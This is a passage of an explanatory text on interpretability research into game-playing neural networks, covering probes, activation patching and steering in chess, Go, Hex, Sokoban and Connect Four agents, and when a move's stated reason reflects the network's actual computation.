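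The concept closest to "it blocks a win" is whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. Probes read this concept more accurately with each layer, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible replies before any search begins. Other concepts were hard to read at every layer, especially those about pawns, though the penalty on weights may partly explain this. Stockfish's general score for threats was easiest to read in an early layer and harder to read in later ones. The network may use that information and then discard it, or convert it into a form that a simple probe cannot read.

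McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's score was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't need to account for such a capture because its search continues until an exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

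Features with simple definitions are usually the easiest to read from a network's internal activity. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) compared two kinds of feature in two Go networks, one trained on human games and the other by reinforcement learning. For the first kind, they wrote rules to detect four board patterns, such as a wall, defined as a row of four adjacent stones of one colour. For the second, they recorded which of 30 common Go terms appeared in each of 458,182 comments that volunteer reviewers had written about 9,524 games.

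Tomlin and colleagues scored each probe by how often it would rank a random position with the feature above a random position without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes for the rule-defined patterns averaged 0.96 in one network and 0.98 in the other, while probes for the reviewers' terms averaged 0.68 and 0.70. Probes detected the patterns best in early layers and the terms best in later ones. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that later layers contain more abstract ideas, similar to those players write about.

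A short rule can find a wall on the raw board, so a probe can, unsurprisingly, find one in the early layers, and this is little evidence of how the network chooses its moves. The lower scores for terms may be due more to the comments than to the networks. Reviewers often don't mention an atari (a threat to capture) because both players have already seen it, so a probe that correctly detects one can still count as wrong.

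### Readable but not necessarily used

Suppose a Connect Four network has one activation, $t$, that is 1 when the opponent threatens to win in column 4, and another, $c$, that is 1 when column 4 is open. If the network's score for playing column 4 is $3c + 0t$, a probe will detect the threat perfectly even though the threat has no effect on the move. Training could produce such a network because the policy and the value estimate share most of their layers, and the value estimate might use $t$ even if the policy does not.

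A probe can also respond to something that merely occurs alongside the feature. McGrath and colleagues note that their probes cannot distinguish a concept from a confounder, and that testing on new positions does not help if the two also occur together there.

Third, the network may have no single representation of the feature. A Connect Four board has 69 possible lines of four, and the network might have a separate detector for each line but never combine the results. A probe that adds up the 69 detectors would then detect threats accurately, although only the probe does the addition. If the policy used the detectors for rows but not those for diagonals, the probe would still detect diagonal threats, but the agent would lose to them.

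Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, combined probes with tests of play to find out whether an agent can act on the concepts that probes find. They studied an AlphaZero-style agent that plays Hex on a 9-by-9 board, using 21 copies saved during training. One of the nine concepts they tested was the bridge, in which two pieces of one colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can take the other to connect the pieces.

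For each concept, Lovering and colleagues generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with its pieces scattered. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed its meaning in Hex. A concept's selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real boards minus its accuracy on the rearranged ones. They then built another 100 boards per concept on which the agent would lose unless it used the pattern correctly.

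By the end of training, probes could detect the useful patterns and the agent used them to win. It did less well with dead cells, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills them. In about a quarter of the tests, it still played in a dead cell. Probes also detected dead cells less accurately, perhaps because an agent that is already winning can waste a move and still win.

The agent began to pass the tests of play before the probes improved, and it passed more often with search than with its policy alone. Lovering and colleagues suggest that search discovers the concepts, and that the network then learns them as training brings its move probabilities closer to the search results. This is plausible because a search can find the right reply to an attack on a bridge by trying it, without recognising the bridge. The explanation "It completes the bridge" might therefore describe the network's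 computation late in training but not earlier, even if the agent played the same move both times. The timing is only rough evidence, however, because a 5% improvement in play and a 5% improvement in a probe's accuracy are not directly comparable.

Lovering and colleagues did not show that the agent's play depended on the activations the probes had read. They also note that the agent could have passed all their tests for useful patterns by blocking a chain that was about to win the game for the opponent. A template with a sentence for each pattern would give several different explanations for moves that the agent might be choosing for the same reason.

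### Probe accuracy and importance

Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Reykjavík University, 2024), measured how well probe accuracy indicates a feature's importance. Pálsson trained versions of Stockfish's neural network on data without positions that had a certain feature, such as an extra queen for one side. Each version then played against the normal one, and the Elo points it lost were used to measure the feature's importance.

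Pálsson compared three kinds of probe and three ways of using their results. The table gives the correlation of each with importance, where 1 would be a perfect match:

| Probe | Accuracy on the normal network | Accuracy minus that on an untrained network | Accuracy minus that on a network trained without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Decision trees | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
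| Small neural network | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.92 |

Accuracy was only moderately correlated with importance, and subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network did not strengthen the correlation. The best predictor of importance was how much harder the feature became to read when the network had not encountered it in training. These correlations are uncertain because the thesis's chart includes only six features. With six points, a correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.96.

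Importance here also means a feature's contribution to playing strength over many games, so one could matter a great deal on average and still play no part in the choice of a particular move.

A probe can also miss information that is present in the network. In another experiment, Pálsson trained a network to compress chess positions and then reconstruct them. The reconstructions showed that the compressed form still contained features such as whether White had a queen, but linear probes often failed to find them. A small neural network used as a probe did better.

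### Changing activations and watching the move

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe reads, researchers change the activations and see whether the move changes. A common method is activation patching. In Connect Four, a researcher could run the network on position B, which has no threat, and save some of its activations. They would then run it on position A, which has a threat in column 4, and replace the corresponding activations with the saved ones. If the network becomes much less likely to play column 4, the replaced activations carried information that the move depended on.

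Researchers can also set activations to zero (ablation) or push them in a chosen direction (steering). McGrath and colleagues warn that such changes can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal play, so that its later layers produce nonsense. Patching reduces this risk because the replacement activations come from a real position, but combining them with the network's other activations may still create a state that never occurs in normal play.

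Most studies measure the effect in log odds. If the network plays a move with probability $p$, its log odds are

$$L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A fall of 1.88, for example, takes a probability of 50% down to 13%.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used patching on a network from Leela Chess Zero, the project that also supplied QUEEN's chess network. They ran the network without search. Like QUEEN's, it has 15 layers and a separate list of activations for each square, so researchers can change what it has computed about one square and leave the others alone.

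In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A program that checked the board after the knight move would find a knight that a pawn can take, but the reason for the move is the rook's checkmate two moves later (counting each player's turn as one move).

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network could solve but a weaker one could not. For each puzzle they made a slightly altered position, usually by adding, removing or moving one piece. They chose alterations that affected the strong network's move but had little effect on the weaker network, to avoid differences that a simple rule of thumb would detect. They then patched activations from the altered position into the original, one square and one layer at a time.

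In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. Patching the most influential square with no obvious role in each puzzle lowered them by only 0.55 on average. In later layers, patching the square of the first move had the largest effect.

The network's attention heads, which pass information between squares, help to explain this shift. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the third move's square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues set that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, to zero, and the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero all at once had much less effect.

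A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Alone, this result shows only that the network's activity contains information about the third move, but together with the patching results, it is good evidence that the network's choice depended on that move.

Some parts of the network match human knowledge of chess. Jenner and colleagues found 78 attention heads that connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. When the researchers blocked the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's square, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. The network seems to use these heads to compute what a piece will be able to do after it moves.

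The puzzles were unusually hard, and the researchers do not suggest that the network looks ahead in every position. They also followed only one line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work to longer lines and found effects from the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was close to the limit of what probes could detect.

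Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and the network gave each a probability of roughly a half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the other line's first move. This suggests that the network compares alternatives, so its internal activity can explain why it chose one move over another, even though it does no search.

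The mechanism varied with the type of position. The head that Jenner and colleagues found was most important when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, as in the knight puzzle. It mattered less in other three-move puzzles. It was also more important in lines that ended in checkmate than in other lines. In some types of three-move puzzle, no single head had a strong effect. Saying that the network "looked ahead" could therefore refer to different computations in different positions.

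Cruz could not determine whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns. A network might have learned many patterns that each span several moves, such as a knight sacrifice on g6 that opens a path for a rook. Such a pattern would make h4 important too, because it works only if the rook can reach that square. Planning should work better than pattern matching in unfamiliar positions, so Cruz suggests testing the network on those or on chess with slightly changed rules. Either way, the move depends on where a piece will go later, which a list of the current board's features leaves out.

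### Solutions the network finds but does not play

A computation may affect the network's output without deciding its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same Leela network with the logit lens, which skips the layers after an intermediate layer and converts that layer's activations directly into move probabilities. This shows which move the network would play if it stopped at that layer.

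In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the final layer ranked a different move first. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. In 97% of them, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose.

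Look-ahead still worked in these positions. Patching the third move's square had the usual effect, but smaller, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy. In one checkmate puzzle, the network gave the correct move a probability of 5.8% and played another move. Cutting the single connection in the twelfth layer reduced that probability to 1.0%, so the connection had supported the correct move.

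About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play. To test this, they measured how much each layer's preferred moves would change concepts from Stockfish 8, such as king safety and threats:

$$\Delta c = \sum_m \pi(m)\,\big(c(s_m) - c(s)\big)$$

Here $\pi(m)$ is the layer's probability for move $m$, $c(s)$ is the concept's value in the current position, and $c(s_m)$ is its value after the move. If a layer gives a 70% probability to a move that raises king safety by 10 points and 30% to one that lowers it by 20, then $\Delta c = 7 - 6 = 1$. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent, and late layers gave more weight to the player's own safety.

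The researchers then steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats. With the best setting, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had missed before steering and missed 129 that it had solved. Steering in random directions helped much less.

This is some of the best evidence that features like those in a template influence a network's moves. "It reduces the opponent's threats" may fairly describe why the network often prefers a quiet move to a winning sacrifice. But with the steering, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the steering did more than undo the final layer's change. Sandmann and colleagues do not explain how the network represents safety, and Stockfish's concepts are only stand-ins for whatever the network computes.

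The final layer improves play overall. In a tournament between the layers, the complete network was rated 2,268 and the version without the last layer 1,670. A preference for safety is sensible in most positions but wrong in these. Finding the right reason inside a network is therefore not enough to explain its move. A program that detected the checkmate in the activations and printed "because it leads to mate" would have described a real part of the computation, but for a move the network did not play.

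### Plans in Sokoban agents

Sokoban offers clearer evidence of planning than chess does. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and cannot pull them, so a single wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, examined a network that has no search program but carries an internal state from each step to the next. They found that this state contained a representation of a plan, which predicted the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead and causally influenced them.

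The plan grew longer and better over the first few steps of a puzzle. The agent sometimes walked in circles during these steps, which gave the network more time to compute, and Taufeeque and colleagues found that training had encouraged this. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that a network of this type solves 4.7% more puzzles if it gets extra time to compute by receiving the first screen ten times before it has to act.

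A step in a circle gives the network time to compute, which no test of board features could reveal. A template would probably label the step a generic move, and a language model might generate a false purpose for it, such as getting into position for a push.

Later, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to read the agent's plans for itself and the boxes at each square. It found signs that the network builds these plans by a kind of search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* went further and worked out much of how the network stores and extends a plan.

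A program could print such a plan as an explanation drawn from the agent's own computation, but the plan would still need checking. The plans that the 2025 probes found often contained mistakes, which the researchers think reflect intermediate stages of planning. If a plan is read too early, the agent might still revise it.

### Computation without a human name

Hand-written features may capture only part of what a strong network computes. Pálsson found that a weighted sum of the features in Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation accounted for about half of the variation in its neural network's scores. The rest may come partly from more complicated combinations of the same features and partly from features that nobody has named.

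The weights also differed, with king safety contributing less than a quarter as much to the network's scores as to the hand-written ones. Explaining the network's scores with "it makes the king safer" would therefore often cite a minor factor. King safety might also be defined differently in the network, since the probes could not recover the hand-written version well from it. In AlphaZero, by contrast, McGrath and colleagues found that king safety and mobility became important predictors of the value estimate late in training, after a period in which material mattered most.

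Networks may also build a judgement from many small cues. Jenner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that networks of this general design tend to combine many short computations. If 40 weak cues each made a block slightly more likely, changing any one of them would have almost no effect, and an explanation that cited a single feature would be inaccurate.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from AlphaZero that were new to people and chose chess positions that illustrated them. Four top grandmasters studied these positions and got better at solving positions of this kind. This suggests that AlphaZero encodes knowledge that even the best human players lack but can learn.

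People can therefore learn a concept from examples before anyone has named it, whereas a template could not mention an unnamed concept. The grandmasters' improvement supports the claim about the game, since the concepts helped them find good moves, though four players are a small sample. It does not show which of AlphaZero's own moves depended on the concepts. To find out, researchers would have to change the corresponding activations and see which moves changed.

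### When "because it blocks" would be justified

A researcher could adapt these methods to test the computation claim for a Connect Four network. Position C is a good place to start because O threatens to win in column 1, at the edge of the board, so blocking O does not also take the centre. Suppose the network plays column 1.

The researcher would first train a probe to detect threats and check that it works for rows, stacks and diagonals, and that it works better than it does on a network with random weights. This identifies activations that might represent the threat. The researcher would then replace those activations with ones from a similar position that has no threat. If the network uses the original activations to block, it should become much less likely to play column 1. Replacing the same number of other activations should change that likelihood far less.

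The reverse experiment would be more convincing. The researcher would take a position with no threat and insert the activations for a threat in column 1. If the network then plays column 1, it is responding to its internal representation of a threat, since the board contains no threat to block. A program that looked up stored results would fail this test, because it has no such representation.

It also matters how much of the decision these activations account for. Let $L(s)$ be the log odds of the block in the original position and $L(s^-)$ the log odds of the same move after an edit that removes the threat from the board. Let $L(s \leftarrow s^-)$ be the log odds in the original position when only the threat activations come from the edited one. Then

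$$\text{share} = \frac{L(s) - L(s \leftarrow s^-)}{L(s) - L(s^-)}$$

Suppose the block has a probability of 90% in the original position, 20% after the edit and 40% after the patch. The log odds are 2.20, −1.39 and −0.41, so the share is 2.60 / 3.58, or about 73%. This would mean that most of the threat's effect on the move passes through the activations that represent it. A share of 10% would mean that the network responds to the discs mainly in some other way, even if a probe detects the threat perfectly. Shares for different groups of activations need not add up to 100%, because the groups can interact or substitute for one another.

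"Blocks a win" also implies that the network treats the threat as a danger. But the agent that Das and colleagues trained earned points for blocking, so it might block because of that reward instead. If the network also estimates the value of each move and does treat the threat as a danger, inserting a threat should lower its estimates for moves that do not block. If inserting one raises the estimate for the block and leaves the others unchanged, "because blocking scores well" would be a more accurate explanation.

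An agent that uses search needs a further test, because the search may find the threat even if the network does not represent it. The researcher could prevent the search from trying O's winning reply in column 1 and change nothing else. If the agent then plays elsewhere, it originally blocked because its search had found that reply. "It blocks a win" would then be a faithful explanation, although patching the network might have revealed nothing.

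The result would apply only to the position tested. As the forgotten puzzles show, a network can compute something that affects its output and still play a different move, so the researcher would have to repeat the experiment in many positions before describing a general habit. The explanation would also need to change if the move depended on a cell that X planned to fill two moves later. A faithful explanation would then name that later move, even if playing in column 1 also blocked a win.
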